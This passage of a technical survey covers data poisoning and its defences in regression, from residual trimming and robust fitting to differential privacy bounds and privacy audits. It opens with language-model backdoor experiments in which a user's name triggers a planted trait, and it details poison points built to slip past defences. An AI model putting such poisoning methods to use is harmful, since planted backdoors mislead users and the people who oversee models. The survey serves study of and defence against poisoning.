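In these formulas, clean records with features along the trigger direction weaken the attack. Clean records without the trigger can strengthen it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found this in language models and proposed a two-feature ridge regression to explain it.

One feature represents the training task and the other a trigger, such as a user's name. The k poisoned examples contain both features and have a response of 1, which stands for an unwanted trait. The n clean examples contain the task without the trigger and have a response of 0. Since the two features always occur together in the poisoned examples, those examples alone cannot show which one causes the trait. The choice between them then depends on the penalty, which favours the feature with larger values because that feature needs a smaller coefficient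 to produce the same response. Clarke and colleagues assume that the task feature has the larger values.

Let a be λ divided by the square of the task feature's value, and let b be the same for the trigger. The poisoned examples pull equally on both contributions to the response. The penalty resists the task's contribution with strength a and the trigger's with strength b. The clean examples add qn to the resistance on the task, where q runs from 0 for unrelated examples to 1 for the same kind of task. The trigger's contribution is therefore

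**1 / (1 + b/k + b/(a + qn)).**

The table uses the constants that Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration, a = 50 and b = 1,500, with k = 5,000 and q = 1.

| Clean examples | Task's contribution | Trigger's contribution | Response to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.8% | 3.2% | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 52.4% | 36.6% | 89.0% |
| 5,000 | 18.6% | 62.6% | 81.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.1% | 76.0% | 77.2% |

Adding clean data slightly weakens the poison on inputs like the poisoned examples but greatly strengthens it on other inputs that contain the trigger. As the amount of clean data grows, the trigger's contribution approaches k/(k + b), which equals ks²/(λ + ks²), where s is the trigger feature's value. A trigger in a direction that the clean data do not use makes the same contribution.

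In the main experiment, the poison was 5,000 lists of numbers. A model instructed to answer only in German wrote them in reply to prompts from a user called Michael. A model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered ordinary questions in German. When Clarke and colleagues added 100,000 lists written for other users without that instruction, the fine-tuned model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never answered other users in German. When they held the total at 30,000 lists, the rate peaked at 58.7% with 30% of the lists poisoned and was zero at both extremes. The ridge model predicts a peak at a poisoned fraction of √q/(1 + √q), so a peak at 30% would correspond to q ≈ 0.18.

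Two other predictions held in this experiment. Replacing the clean lists with general instruction data, which corresponds to q = 0, reduced the rate to zero, and so did removing the names.

A small network trained on handwritten digits behaved similarly. The attacker put a white patch on 500 digits from 0 to 4 and labelled them 7. The network then classified 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7, and adding 9,000 clean digits from 0 to 4 to the training data raised this to 60.5%. Without the clean digits, the poison worked on patched digits from 0 to 4, but the network also classified 83.5% of unpatched ones as 7. This matches the first row of the table, where nearly all of the effect belongs to the task.

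The ridge model matches the shapes of the curves, but not their exact values, since Clarke and colleagues did not estimate a and b from data. Some results contradict the model. With these constants and no clean data, it limits the trigger's contribution to at most 3.2%, but one language model learned the German trait from 50,000 poisoned lists alone. The ridge model also predicts that more examples of both kinds always strengthen the trigger. In an experiment that transmitted harmful behaviour instead of German, however, 4,743 poisoned and 95,257 clean examples gave a rate of 70%, while 150,000 of each gave only 26%. The German trait never appeared when plain gradient descent replaced the usual adaptive method, and the ridge model has no term that could account for this.

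## What trimming and robust fitting can stop

A penalty shrinks the effect of poison points but leaves them in the data. A defender can also try to exclude them without knowing which they are. The simplest way is to discard the records that fit the model worst.

### Trimming the largest residuals

Jagielski and colleagues proposed a defence called TRIM for linear regression, with or without a penalty. The training set holds n + k records, and the defender has to know or guess k. TRIM has four steps:

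1. Pick n records at random and fit the model to them.
2. Calculate the residual of every record, including the ones left out.
3. Keep the n records with the smallest residuals and refit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the fitting objective stops falling.

Neither step 2 nor step 3 can raise the objective, and the number of subsets is finite, so TRIM always stops. In tests it took a few dozen rounds at most.

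Suppose a one-feature dataset has ten clean records with feature values of ±1, all exactly on the line y = x, and the attacker adds (2, −6). If the first subset TRIM fits includes the poison point, the coefficient is −0.23. The residuals are then 5.5 in magnitude for the poison point and 1.2 for the clean records, so TRIM drops the poison point and recovers the coefficient of 1.

TRIM searches for the subset of records and the coefficients that together minimize its objective. Jagielski and colleagues prove a guarantee for the optimal solution, which TRIM does not always find. Because TRIM could choose the subset containing only the clean records, the optimal solution's objective is no higher than that of the clean fit. At least n − k of the records kept in the optimal solution are clean. The average squared residual on those clean records is therefore at most n/(n − k) times the clean fit's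 average loss, including the penalty. At a poisoning rate of 20%, this bound is a third higher than the clean fit's loss.

### Drug doses, loans and house prices

Jagielski and colleagues tested TRIM on three datasets. One came from patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and the model predicted each patient's weekly dose from demographic, genetic and medical information. The other two contained loan interest rates and house sale prices. They used 1,400 records from each dataset, trained on a third of them, and tested poisoning rates from 4% to 20%. Every value, including those of the poison points, lay between 0 and 1.

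The strongest attack raised the mean squared error to as much as 156 times the clean model's. The table shows the attack's effect on predicted warfarin doses at a poisoning rate of 20%.

| Share of patients | Minimum change in dose, ridge | Minimum change in dose, LASSO |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 87% | 93% |
| 50% | 151% | 139% |
| 25% | 274% | 224% |
| 10% | 460% | 359% |

At a poisoning rate of 8%, the predicted dose still changed by at least 75% for half the patients. Attacks prepared on substitute data were usually about as strong as those prepared on the real training data, although on the house data their effect ranged from half as large to almost twice as large.

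With TRIM, the error of ridge regression and LASSO stayed within 1% of the clean model's or fell below it. Older defences did much worse. For ridge regression on the house data, the poison raised the error 60-fold. RANSAC, which fits the model to random subsets and looks for one with few outliers, reduced this to 4.7 times the clean error. RONI, which rejects records that worsen predictions on a validation sample, raised the undefended error by 18%. Huber regression, which penalises large residuals in proportion to their size instead of their square, raised it to 3.3 times the undefended level.

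These results probably flatter TRIM. The defender knew the number of poison points, and the attacker had designed them to damage an undefended model.

### From prediction error to coefficients

The attacks were meant to raise prediction error, and Jagielski and colleagues did not report coefficients. The attacks changed predictions so much that they must have changed the coefficients substantially too. However, when features are correlated, TRIM could return the error to its clean level without restoring every coefficient.

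For least squares, TRIM's guarantee does imply a loose limit on the coefficients. Let S be the sum of the squared residuals of the clean fit β₀ on the clean data. On the clean records that the best answer keeps, the squared residuals of both models sum to at most S. The two models' predictions for these records therefore differ by a vector of length at most 2√S, which gives

**‖β̂ − β₀‖ ≤ 2√S / σ′,**

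where σ′ is the smallest singular value of those records' feature matrix. If the trimming removes every clean record that carries information about some feature, σ′ is zero and the limit disappears.

Suppose five of 100 patients had a rare, harmful exposure that raised their outcome by about 1. The attacker adds five false exposed patients, all with the same outcome, 1 below the unexposed average. The defender has to drop five records. If outcomes otherwise vary little, dropping the five real exposed patients gives the lowest objective, because the false records are identical and leave no residuals, whereas the real ones vary naturally. The exposure then gets a coefficient of about −1. TRIM's guarantee still holds, because the model fits the other 95 real patients well.

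### Poison that the fit passes through

TRIM can also fail to find the correct answer when that answer has the lowest loss. In the ten-record example, suppose the attacker adds (20, −20) instead of (2, −6). This point has so much leverage that any fit that includes it passes close to it. If the first subset contains the point, the fitted coefficient is −0.96. The poison point then has a residual of 0.9 and the clean records have residuals of 2.0, so TRIM keeps the poison and discards a clean record. Refitting changes nothing, so TRIM stops.

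The clean fit has an objective of zero, far below the poisoned fit's, but TRIM finds it only if the first subset omits the poison. The chance of this is 1 in 11 here. With 100 clean records and five poison points, it is about 1 in 97 million.

Huber regression does no better. It caps each record's residual, but a record's influence on the coefficients also scales with its features, so a distant record can still outweigh many ordinary ones. With a cap of 1, the distant point moves the coefficient to −0.975, slightly further than the −0.951 under ordinary least squares. *Robust regression with covariate filtering* (2020) notes that Huber regression has proven error bounds for corrupted responses, but that nobody had derived such bounds for corrupted features.

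### Starting from small groups

A small random group of records is much more likely to be free of poison than a large one. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience*, built a defence called Proda on this idea. It draws many random groups of m records and fits a model to each. It then refits each model to the n records closest to it and returns the refitted model with the smallest average squared residual.

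If a share θ of the data is poison, a group of m records is clean with probability of about (1 − θ)ᵐ. For Proda, Wen and colleagues draw enough groups that the chance of none being clean is less than 1 in 100,000. At θ = 20%, this takes 38 groups of six records, but about 807,000 groups of 50. Since m has to exceed the number of features, using all 275 features of the house data would take more than 10²⁷ groups. Wen and colleagues tested Proda on only three to eight features per dataset. They estimate that TRIM took 0.02 seconds on average, compared with 807 seconds for Proda with groups of 50, though they emphasise that TRIM could take exponential time in the worst case.

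With large enough groups, Proda and TRIM left similar errors. Wen and colleagues measured these errors on the records that each defence had kept, so some were lower than the error on the clean data. Underestimating the poisoning rate left a much larger error. When Proda assumed a rate of 10% and the true rate was 20%, the error for LASSO on the house data was 0.075, compared with 0.03 on clean data and 0.10 without a defence. Overestimating the rate mainly increased the running time.

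Wen and colleagues also proposed a stronger attack, Nopt, which searches for poison points that maximise the loss on the clean and poisoned data together. The earlier attack counted only the clean data. At a poisoning rate of 20%, Nopt produced a larger error than the earlier attack for all four models on all four datasets, from 8% larger to about four times as large. But this error was measured on the clean and poisoned training data together, which is what Nopt maximises. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that Nopt does more harm to predictions for new records or to the coefficients.

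Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, found that poisoning designed to be inconspicuous gets past leading defences for regression. They also object that most defences unrealistically assume the defender knows what share of the data is poisoned.

### Looking at gradients instead of residuals

A record's gradient, which measures its pull on the coefficients, is its residual times its features, so a defender who examines the gradients can catch a distant point with a small residual. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018) turned this into a general defence in *Sever*, the one Lu and colleagues tested on handwritten digits. Sever fits the model, calculates every record's gradient and finds the direction in which the gradients vary most. It then removes some of the records that are most extreme along that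 direction and refits, repeating these steps until the variation is small enough.

In the example with (20, −20), the gradient has magnitude 19.5 for the poison point and 1.95 for each clean record. Sever scores records by the square of this magnitude, so the poison point's score is 100 times as high as a clean record's, although its residual is half as large.

Sever's guarantee requires that the clean gradients do not vary too much in any direction. The loss on clean data then ends up close to its minimum, and the bound on the gap does not grow with the number of features. If the clean loss also curves upward in every direction, as it does when no combination of features is nearly constant, the coefficients end up close to their true values too, at a distance at most proportional to √θ. On drug-design data with 10% poison, Sever left a mean squared error of 1.42, compared with 1.23 on clean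 data and between 1.51 and 2.33 for other defences.

### What stronger guarantees assume

Klivans, Kothari and Meka (2018), in *Efficient Algorithms for Outlier-Robust Regression*, gave the first polynomial-time method with a guarantee against corrupted features and responses. The method replaces TRIM's search over subsets with a convex problem, for which a computer can find the best answer. They also proved that no method can succeed without some assumption about how the clean features are distributed. The exposure example shows why, since all the information about one coefficient came from five real patients, and nothing in the data distinguished them from five false ones. This cannot happen in large samples with normally distributed features, because many records then carry information about every coefficient.

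*Efficient Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Robust Linear Regression* (Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart, 2018) bounds the error in the coefficients themselves. If the features are normal, uncorrelated and on a common scale, the estimated coefficient vector is within a distance of order θ log(1/θ)σ of the true one, where σ is now the standard deviation of the noise. No method can avoid an error of order θσ, even with infinite data. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination* (2023) achieves this smaller error in almost linear time, but against a weaker attacker, who cannot choose which clean records to replace.

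Correlated features make the problem harder. *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (Adil, Błasiok and colleagues, 2026) compares methods for an attacker who inspects all the data and then replaces any share θ of it. The table gives three of the guarantees for d normally distributed features. It leaves out constants, and the numbers of records also leave out logarithmic factors. κ is the variance of the features in their most variable direction divided by their variance in the least variable direction.

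| Features | Records needed | Error | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated, common scale | d/θ² | σθ log(1/θ) | none |
| Any correlations, slower method | d²/θ² | σθ log(1/θ) | none |
| Any correlations, fast method | d/θ⁴ | σ√(θκ) | θκ small |

Adil and colleagues introduced the fast method. It needs fewer records than the slower one only when d exceeds about 1/θ², which is 10,000 features for 1% poison. The earlier pair of correlated features has κ = 19, so with 1% poison the error would be of order 0.44σ for the fast method and 0.05σ for the slower one. Adil and colleagues also give evidence that when θκ is large, efficient methods need many more than d records to do much better than setting every coefficient to zero.

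The table gives the typical error in predictions. In a direction where the features have variance v, the error in the coefficients can be 1/√v times as large. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the combinations of coefficients that the clean data determine least well, which are also the easiest to attack.

### When a robust average is not enough

Another kind of defence changes how the software fits the model. Gradient descent moves the coefficients in small steps against the average of the records' gradients, and one extreme gradient can dominate that average. The defender can replace the average with the geometric median, the vector with the smallest total distance to all the gradients. Another option is the clipped mean, which shortens every gradient longer than a limit Δ before averaging.

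Hoang's theorem in *The poison of dimensionality* concerns how these two defences perform when a model has many features. With n honest records, k poison points and d features, the attacker can hold gradient descent at any target β* if

**d ≥ 169n²/k².**

With one poison point per 100 honest records, this means 1.69 million features. "Hold" means the coefficients stay at the target if they reach it. The theorem does not show that they reach it from the usual starting point.

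Each honest gradient points along its record's feature vector. When the number of dimensions d is large, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any given direction, so only about 1/√d of an honest gradient's length points toward the correct coefficients. The attacker, however, can aim each poison gradient exactly. Once the defence has limited the length of every gradient, one poison point has about as much effect as √d honest records, and the attack succeeds when k√d is large compared with n.

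In linear regression with the geometric median, an attacker can make poisoned points look ordinary by drawing their features from the same distribution as the honest ones and setting their responses to exactly what the target model predicts. These points have zero residuals under the target model, so a residual check against that model would flag honest records instead.

The theorem assumes that the honest feature vectors are random and equally likely to point in any direction, and that the attacker can choose the poison features freely. It also requires at least 1,024 features and at least 6,272 d ln d honest records, which means at least 44 million records, and about 150 billion in the example with 1.69 million features. But the constant 169 is much larger than necessary. For linear regression without noise, the geometric median's actual threshold is close to 0.64n²/k² when records greatly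 outnumber features. One poison point per 100 honest records is then enough at about 6,400 features.

For logistic regression, the theorem holds in full only for the geometric median. The clipped mean case needs poison gradients of a particular length as well as direction, so it relies on a lemma that fails for logistic regression. Suitable points always exist if Δ‖β*‖ is at most 0.2785, but the clipped mean result cannot hold for every target and every Δ. If Δ is so large that nothing gets clipped, the clipped mean is an ordinary average, and the number of poison points needed again grows with the length of the target.

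With enough records, the linear regression method of Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart keeps the coefficients close to their true values despite poisoning, even in high dimensions. This guarantee holds for normal, uncorrelated features on a common scale, which satisfy Hoang's assumption about directions. It therefore contradicts, for linear regression, Hoang's suggestion that defence may be hopeless in high dimensions whichever reasonable rule combines the gradients. The weakness lies in the geometric median and the clipped mean, not in high dimension alone.

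### Using fewer features

Hoang proposes reducing the number of features, which gives the attacker fewer directions to exploit. The experiments used 5,000 simulated honest records with independent features, sorted from most to least important, and trained models on only the first d features. The defences were two other robust averages. One takes the median of each coordinate, and the other drops each coordinate's most extreme values before averaging.

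As d grew, the error first fell, then rose, and eventually exceeded the error of a model with every coefficient at zero. The best d was smaller when there was more poison. With the trimmed average, two poison gradients among 5,002 were enough to seriously damage linear regression. Classifiers of handwritten digits and clothing showed the same pattern with one poison gradient in each batch of 1,000.

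The attacker in these experiments inserted gradients directly and chose new ones at every step. An attacker who can only add fixed training points generally cannot do this, and in logistic regression some of the gradients may not correspond to any data point. Data poisoning may therefore be less effective than these results suggest.

Dropping features can also make the remaining coefficients harder to interpret. The simulated features were independent, so removing some did not change the true coefficients of the others. When features are correlated, the remaining coefficients include part of the effect of those removed, and a coefficient can change sign even if no data is poisoned.

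## How privacy noise limits a poisoning attack

Trimming and robust fitting are attempts to identify bad rows. Differential privacy instead limits the effect of every row and adds random noise to mask the effect that remains. It was designed to protect the people in a dataset, but it also limits what an attacker can achieve by changing a few rows. Here n is the total number of rows, and k is the number the attacker changes.

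### Neighbouring datasets and sensitivity

Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one row. A learner that uses random noise is ε-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of coefficient vectors,

**P(β̂ ∈ S, given D) ≤ exp(ε) · P(β̂ ∈ S, given D′).**

With ε = 0.1, changing one row can raise the probability of any outcome by at most 11%. With ε = 1, it can raise it by a factor of up to 2.7. When ε is small, someone who sees the coefficients therefore learns little about any one row, even if they know all the others. An ordinary ridge or logistic fit is not private for any ε, because without noise, changing a row usually raises the probability of the new coefficients from 0 to 1.

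The amount of noise a learner needs depends on its sensitivity, which is the furthest its fitted coefficients can move between neighbouring datasets. *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate, 2009) bounds the sensitivity of logistic regression with a ridge penalty when no feature vector is longer than 1.

Let β̂ be the fit to D, let β̂′ be the fit to D′, and let g be the gradient of the fitting objective on D, so that g(β̂) = 0. The objective on D′ has zero gradient at β̂′, and the two objectives differ only in the row that changed. So g(β̂′) equals the gradient of the old row minus that of the new one. In logistic regression a row's gradient has length (1 − p)‖x‖, which is at most 1, so g(β̂′) has length at most 2. The penalty gives the objective a curvature of at least λ in every direction, so g must grow by at least λ for each unit of distance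 from β̂. Therefore

λ‖β̂′ − β̂‖ ≤ ‖g(β̂′)‖ ≤ 2, or **‖β̂′ − β̂‖ ≤ 2/λ.**

With λ = 10, changing one row moves the coefficients by at most 0.2. Adding or deleting a row involves only one gradient, so it moves them by at most 0.1. Chaudhuri and colleagues average the losses, so their penalty strength c corresponds to λ = nc and their bound is 2/(nc).

The bound is often loose. With a single feature, the gradients of two rows can differ by at most about 1.05 instead of 2, which nearly halves the bound. The clean data also add curvature that isn't part of the argument. But the bound holds for every possible dataset, as privacy requires, including one that an attacker has designed.

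The proof also requires the learner to reject or shrink any feature vector longer than 1 and to penalize every coefficient, including the intercept. LASSO's penalty has no curvature, so the proof does not cover it. Ridge regression needs a further limit because its residuals can grow without bound. If responses lie between −1 and 1 and the learner only considers coefficient vectors of length at most 2, no residual exceeds 3, and the same argument gives a sensitivity of at most 6/λ.

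### Noise in the output or in the objective

Output perturbation fits the model as usual and then adds a random vector b to the coefficients. Chaudhuri and colleagues draw b with a probability density proportional to

exp(−(λε/2)‖b‖).

If one row changes, the fit moves by at most 2/λ, so the noise needed to produce any given output changes in length by at most 2/λ. The density of that output therefore changes by a factor of at most exp((λε/2)(2/λ)) = exp(ε), which is the privacy guarantee.

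With d features, the noise has an average length of 2d/(λε). For two features, λ = 10 and ε = 0.1, the average length is 4, which is longer than many coefficient vectors a user might want to estimate. If λ grows in proportion to n, as it does with a fixed penalty on averaged losses, making the dataset 100 times as large reduces the noise to a hundredth of its length.

Objective perturbation adds the term bᵀβ to the fitting objective before minimising it. The noise then acts like an extra pull of fixed strength and direction. Its size depends on how much one row can change the gradient, not on how far the row can move the coefficients. At any given β, swapping one row changes the total pull by at most 2, so a density proportional to exp(−ε′‖b‖/2) hides the swap up to a factor of exp(ε′). The swap also changes the curvature of the objective, which alters how densely the noise spreads over the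 possible outputs. To allow for this in logistic regression, Chaudhuri and colleagues set

ε′ = ε − 2 log(1 + 1/(4λ)).

With λ = 10 and ε = 0.1, the allowance takes about half of ε, leaving ε′ = 0.051. If the allowance would take all of ε, the method strengthens the penalty.

In objective perturbation, the noise vector b shifts the coefficients by roughly H⁻¹b, where H is the Hessian of the fitting objective, so it has little effect in directions where the data are informative. Output perturbation instead adds the same amount of noise in every direction. In experiments by Chaudhuri and colleagues, objective perturbation generally gave more accurate classifiers than output perturbation.

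Both methods assume that the choice of λ reveals nothing about the data, which is not true of ordinary cross-validation. Chaudhuri and colleagues therefore also give a private way to choose λ, though it needs considerably more data. It trains models with different penalties on separate parts of the data, then uses a randomised rule to pick one.

### From one row to k rows

Changing k rows one at a time produces a chain of k + 1 datasets, each a neighbour of the next, so any limit on the effect of one row also limits the effect of the whole attack. For logistic regression with feature vectors of length at most 1, changing k rows moves the coefficients by at most 2k/λ, even without noise. An attacker must therefore change at least λΔ/2 rows to move them a distance Δ.

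Noise adds a limit on probabilities. Ma and colleagues show that if the attacker's cost C can't be negative, as with ½‖β̂ − β*‖², then

**E[C] on the poisoned data ≥ exp(−kε) · E[C] on the clean data,**

where E is the average over the learner's noise. The proof writes the expected cost as the integral of P(C > a) over all a ≥ 0. Changing one row can reduce each of these probabilities by a factor of at most exp(ε), so it can reduce the integral by at most the same factor. Repeating this k times gives the result. For an attacker who maximises error, the expected loss can rise by a factor of at most exp(kε).

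To divide the expected cost by τ, an attacker must therefore change at least (log τ)/ε rows. The table gives this minimum, rounded up.

| Expected cost falls to | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| one half | 70 rows | 7 rows | 1 row |
| one tenth | 231 rows | 24 rows | 3 rows |
| one hundredth | 461 rows | 47 rows | 5 rows |

The guarantee covers every attack, known or unknown, on any ε-private learner. If an attack reduced the cost by more than the bound allows, the learner could not be ε-private, so attacks can also be used to measure privacy leakage.

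However, these minimums do not grow with the size of the dataset. An attacker who controls 1% of a million rows can change 10,000 of them, and with ε = 0.1 the bound allows the cost to fall by a factor of exp(1,000). The guarantee is therefore useful against an attacker who controls a few rows, but not one who controls a fixed share of a large dataset.

Many private learners satisfy only a weaker condition, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, which adds a small constant δ to the right-hand side of the definition. Ma and colleagues prove a similar bound for these learners, but it requires a cost with a known maximum and falls to zero after a finite number of changed rows. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.00001 and a clean cost of half the maximum, the bound reaches zero after 86. Under pure ε-privacy, by contrast, no attacker can reduce a positive expected cost to zero.

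### Attacks on private learners

Ma and colleagues also designed attacks to test how much protection privacy gives in practice. The attacker knows the training data, the learner and the distribution of the learner's noise, but not the noise the learner will draw. The attacker may alter up to k rows within the learner's limits, changing only the features in logistic regression and both features and responses in ridge regression.

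The attacker must first choose which rows to alter. "Shallow" selection calculates the gradient of the expected cost with respect to each row and picks the k rows where it is steepest. "Deep" selection runs a trial attack that may alter every row, with a penalty on the size of the changes, and picks the k rows that moved furthest. The trial can reveal rows that matter only after a large change, which a gradient at the starting point would miss.

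The attack then improves the chosen rows by stochastic gradient descent. Each step draws a new noise vector, fits the noisy model and computes the implicit gradient at that fit. The gradient from a single draw is unreliable, but the average over many draws is the gradient of the expected cost. A simpler version sets the noise to zero and attacks the ordinary learner as a stand-in for the private one. Deep selection combined with noisy gradients was generally the most effective.

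The clearest test of a parameter-targeting attack used 317 simulated points with two features, and the attacker could alter every point. The learner was logistic regression with objective perturbation (λ = 10, ε = 0.1). Without noise, the clean data gave coefficients of (1.86, 1.85), and the attacker's target was (2.6, 0). The attack moved the noise-free coefficients to (2.21, 0.04), removing nearly all of the second feature's apparent effect.

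Ma and colleagues obtained the target by fitting ordinary logistic regression to another set of 317 points, so without noise, an attacker who copied those points would hit the target exactly. With noise, however, the expected cost was 2.12 on the copied points and 1.08 on the poisoned ones. Without noise, the cost on the poisoned points would be only 0.08, so most of the 1.08 comes from noise. Under objective perturbation, an attacker can reduce the effect of the noise by choosing data that give the objective more curvature, which can lower the expected cost even if the noiseless fit is slightly farther from the target.

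An attacker who alters fewer rows achieves less. The expected cost was 3.43 with ten altered rows, compared with 1.20 when all 317 could change, and it fell as the number of altered rows, k, rose from 20 to 100. The penalty alone explains part of this, because it lets each changed row move the noise-free coefficients by at most 0.2. The target is 1.99 from the clean fit, so without noise an attack would need at least ten rows to reach it.

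Weaker privacy also helped the attacker. As Ma and colleagues raised ε from 0.1 to 0.5, the attack with 100 altered rows reduced the cost further and came close to the theoretical bound.

In two tests on real data, the attacker targeted predictions instead of coefficients. One test used six measurements from each of 310 orthopaedic patients to classify their spines as normal or abnormal, with ε = 0.1. The attacker wanted the model to classify ten similar abnormal patients as normal. Against both kinds of noise, the attack brought the expected loss on these ten patients below 0.69, the loss of a model that gives each class a probability of 50%. This shows that the scores favored "normal" on average, but not that every noisy model would misclassify every patient.

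The other test used ridge regression with ε = 1 to predict the quality of 1,598 red wines. The attacker wanted one of the worst wines to receive a top score. Altering 100 wines, or 6.3% of the data, brought the attacker substantially closer to that goal under both kinds of noise. The theoretical bound guaranteed no meaningful protection here, because exp(−100) is practically zero.

### Why the attacks fall short of the bound

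In most of these experiments, the attacks reduced the cost much less than the bound allows. With 317 altered points and ε = 0.1, the bound allows the cost to fall to about 10⁻¹⁴ times its clean value, but the best attack left it at about 1. Ma and colleagues suggest that their attacks may be too weak, or that the bound may be loose because it relies only on the definition of privacy and doesn't account for how the learner works.

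For output perturbation, a short calculation shows that the bound is very loose. The noise has a mean of zero and does not depend on the data, so the expected cost splits into two parts:

E[C] = ½‖β̂ − β*‖² + 2d(d + 1)/(λε)²,

where β̂ is now the noise-free fit. The attacker can affect only the first part. If the learner in the two-feature example used output perturbation, the clean cost would be 2 from the distance and 12 from the noise. Even an attacker who hit the target exactly would lower the total only from 14 to 12, but the bound suggests that 24 changed rows might be enough to reduce it to 1.4.

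This protection is of little use to the user, because the noise has an average length of 4, while the coefficient vector has a length of only 2.6. The noise limits the attack mainly by making the learned coefficients inaccurate even without poisoning.

With more data, most of the protection comes from the penalty. Suppose the dataset is 100 times as large and λ is 1,000, so that the clean fit stays the same. The noise now adds only 0.001 to the cost. Under the privacy bound, a tenfold reduction at ε = 0.1 still takes at least 24 changed rows. But each row can now move the fit by at most 0.002, and a tenfold reduction requires moving it by about 1.36, so the attacker must change at least 680 rows. The sensitivity limit is therefore far stronger than the guarantee that Ma and colleagues derive from it, although the limit applies only to this kind of learner.

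A more detailed description of the noise can also give better guarantees. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses a learner's whole privacy profile, which gives the smallest δ that holds at each ε, instead of a single (ε, δ) pair. It also treats added and deleted rows separately, which can strengthen the guarantees. The experiments used image classifiers, not linear models.

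Tests of differential privacy as a defence for neural networks have had mixed results. The usual method is to clip each record's gradient and add noise during training. *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023) reports that an early study found some protection against particular poisoning attacks but unpromising results against backdoors. Jagielski and Oprea later argued that differential privacy alone cannot defend against poisoning.

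### When a private estimator is robust

Later theory asks how closely privacy and robustness are related when the aim is to estimate true coefficients from a random sample. One direction follows directly from the definition. Suppose a private estimator misses the truth by more than some distance with probability q. After an attacker changes k rows, the probability of such a miss is at most

exp(kε) · q.

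*From Robustness to Privacy and Back* (Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou, 2023) includes a proof of this long-known fact. With ε = 0.1 and a failure probability on clean data of q = 1%, changing 24 rows raises the limit on the failure probability to 11%, and changing 47 raises it above 100%, which makes it useless. With ε = 1, the limit is useful after 50 changed rows only if the failure probability on clean data is below about 10⁻²². *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* (Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues, 2022) notes that most computationally efficient private estimators at the time did not succeed with such high probability.

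### Turning a robust estimator into a private one

*Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations* (2021) gives two reasons why a robust estimator is not automatically private. First, privacy has to hold for every dataset, while robustness guarantees make sense only for data from a reasonable distribution. Second, privacy must hide changes to ordinary records as well as outliers. TRIM, for example, may discard an extreme outlier, but its coefficients still shift when an ordinary record changes.

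Asi and colleagues and Hopkins and colleagues independently found the same general conversion. It gives every candidate coefficient vector t a score, the smallest number of rows that someone would have to change to make the robust estimator return t, or something very close to it. The private estimator then picks t at random, with probability proportional to

exp(−(ε/2) · score(t)).

The score of t is the number of rows an attacker would have to poison to reach t. The private estimator therefore favours coefficients that can be reached by poisoning few rows, and a robust estimator ensures that these are all near the true coefficients. Changing one row changes every score by at most 1, which makes the choice private.

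Asi and colleagues show how much robustness this takes. Suppose the estimator's output always has length at most R, and α₀ is a precision no coarser than its error. With failure probability q, the robust estimator has to withstand

2[d log(R/α₀ + 1) + log(1/q)]/ε

changed rows. For two coefficients, R = 10, α₀ = 0.1, q = 5% and ε = 0.1, this is 245 rows. That would be 77% of the 317 points in the earlier example, which no estimator could withstand, but only 2.4% of a dataset with 10,000 rows. If the condition holds, the private estimator's error is at most four times the robust one's, with probability at least 1 − 2q.

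For a single bounded quantity, the two results together imply that the best possible error under ε-privacy is the same, up to a constant factor, as the best possible error when an attacker can change about (log n)/ε rows. Asi and colleagues assume that ε is well above (log n)/n, and the two errors hold with slightly different failure probabilities. With d coefficients, the errors can differ by roughly a factor of d, so the equivalence is tight only when d is small.

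The conversion can still work well with many coefficients. For linear regression with normally distributed features and noise, Asi and colleagues obtain an error in the coefficients of order

σ[√(d/n) + d/(nε)],

ignoring logarithmic factors, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the responses. The first term is the ordinary sampling error and the second is the cost of privacy. Privacy costs less than sampling error once n exceeds d/ε², which is 1,000 rows for ten features and ε = 0.1. The result requires limits, known in advance, on the length of the true coefficient vector and on the variance of the features.

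Hopkins and colleagues can drop the limit on the coefficients if they accept the weaker guarantee of (ε, δ)-privacy. On every dataset, the robust estimator must then return either no estimate or one that changing a few rows cannot move far. They also found that a more specialised analysis needs fewer records than the general conversion when the aim is to estimate every entry of a high-dimensional mean accurately.

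Calculating the scores is usually impractical because it requires finding the smallest attack for every possible target. Hopkins and colleagues made the conversion efficient for the mean and covariance of normal data by replacing the exact count with a convex approximation. *Sample-Optimal Private Regression in Polynomial Time* (2025) gives the first efficient private regression method that needs no more records than necessary. The method also tolerates corrupted rows.

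An efficient private regression method with a small enough failure probability is also an efficient robust one. Adil and colleagues give evidence that efficient robust regression needs extra records, and they use this connection to argue that efficient private regression does too.

Most of this theory measures error against the true population coefficients, but a parameter-targeting attack also threatens someone who only wants the fit to the uncorrupted data. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) shows that the conversion still works for quantities computed from the sample, including the linear regression fit, provided that the robust estimator recovers the value for the uncorrupted sample. The analysis has to be more precise in this case because sampling error no longer masks the error that privacy adds.

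## Using poison points to measure privacy leakage

If a learner is ε-differentially private, changing k rows can raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most exp(kε). Ma and colleagues used this fact to limit what an attacker can achieve, but it can also be used to test a claim of privacy. If poisoning k rows makes some outcome more than exp(kε) times as likely, the learner is not ε-differentially private.

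Let S be a set of coefficient vectors. Let p₀ be the probability that training on the clean data gives coefficients in S, and let p₁ be the same probability for the poisoned data. Then

**ε ≥ (1/k) log(p₁/p₀).**

Here ε is the true ε, the smallest value for which the learner's guarantee holds. The stated ε is the value the learner's designers claim. A privacy audit is an experiment that uses this inequality to find a lower bound on the true ε. If the bound is above the stated ε, there is an error in the proof or the software. Otherwise, the bound is still a minimum for how much the learner leaks.

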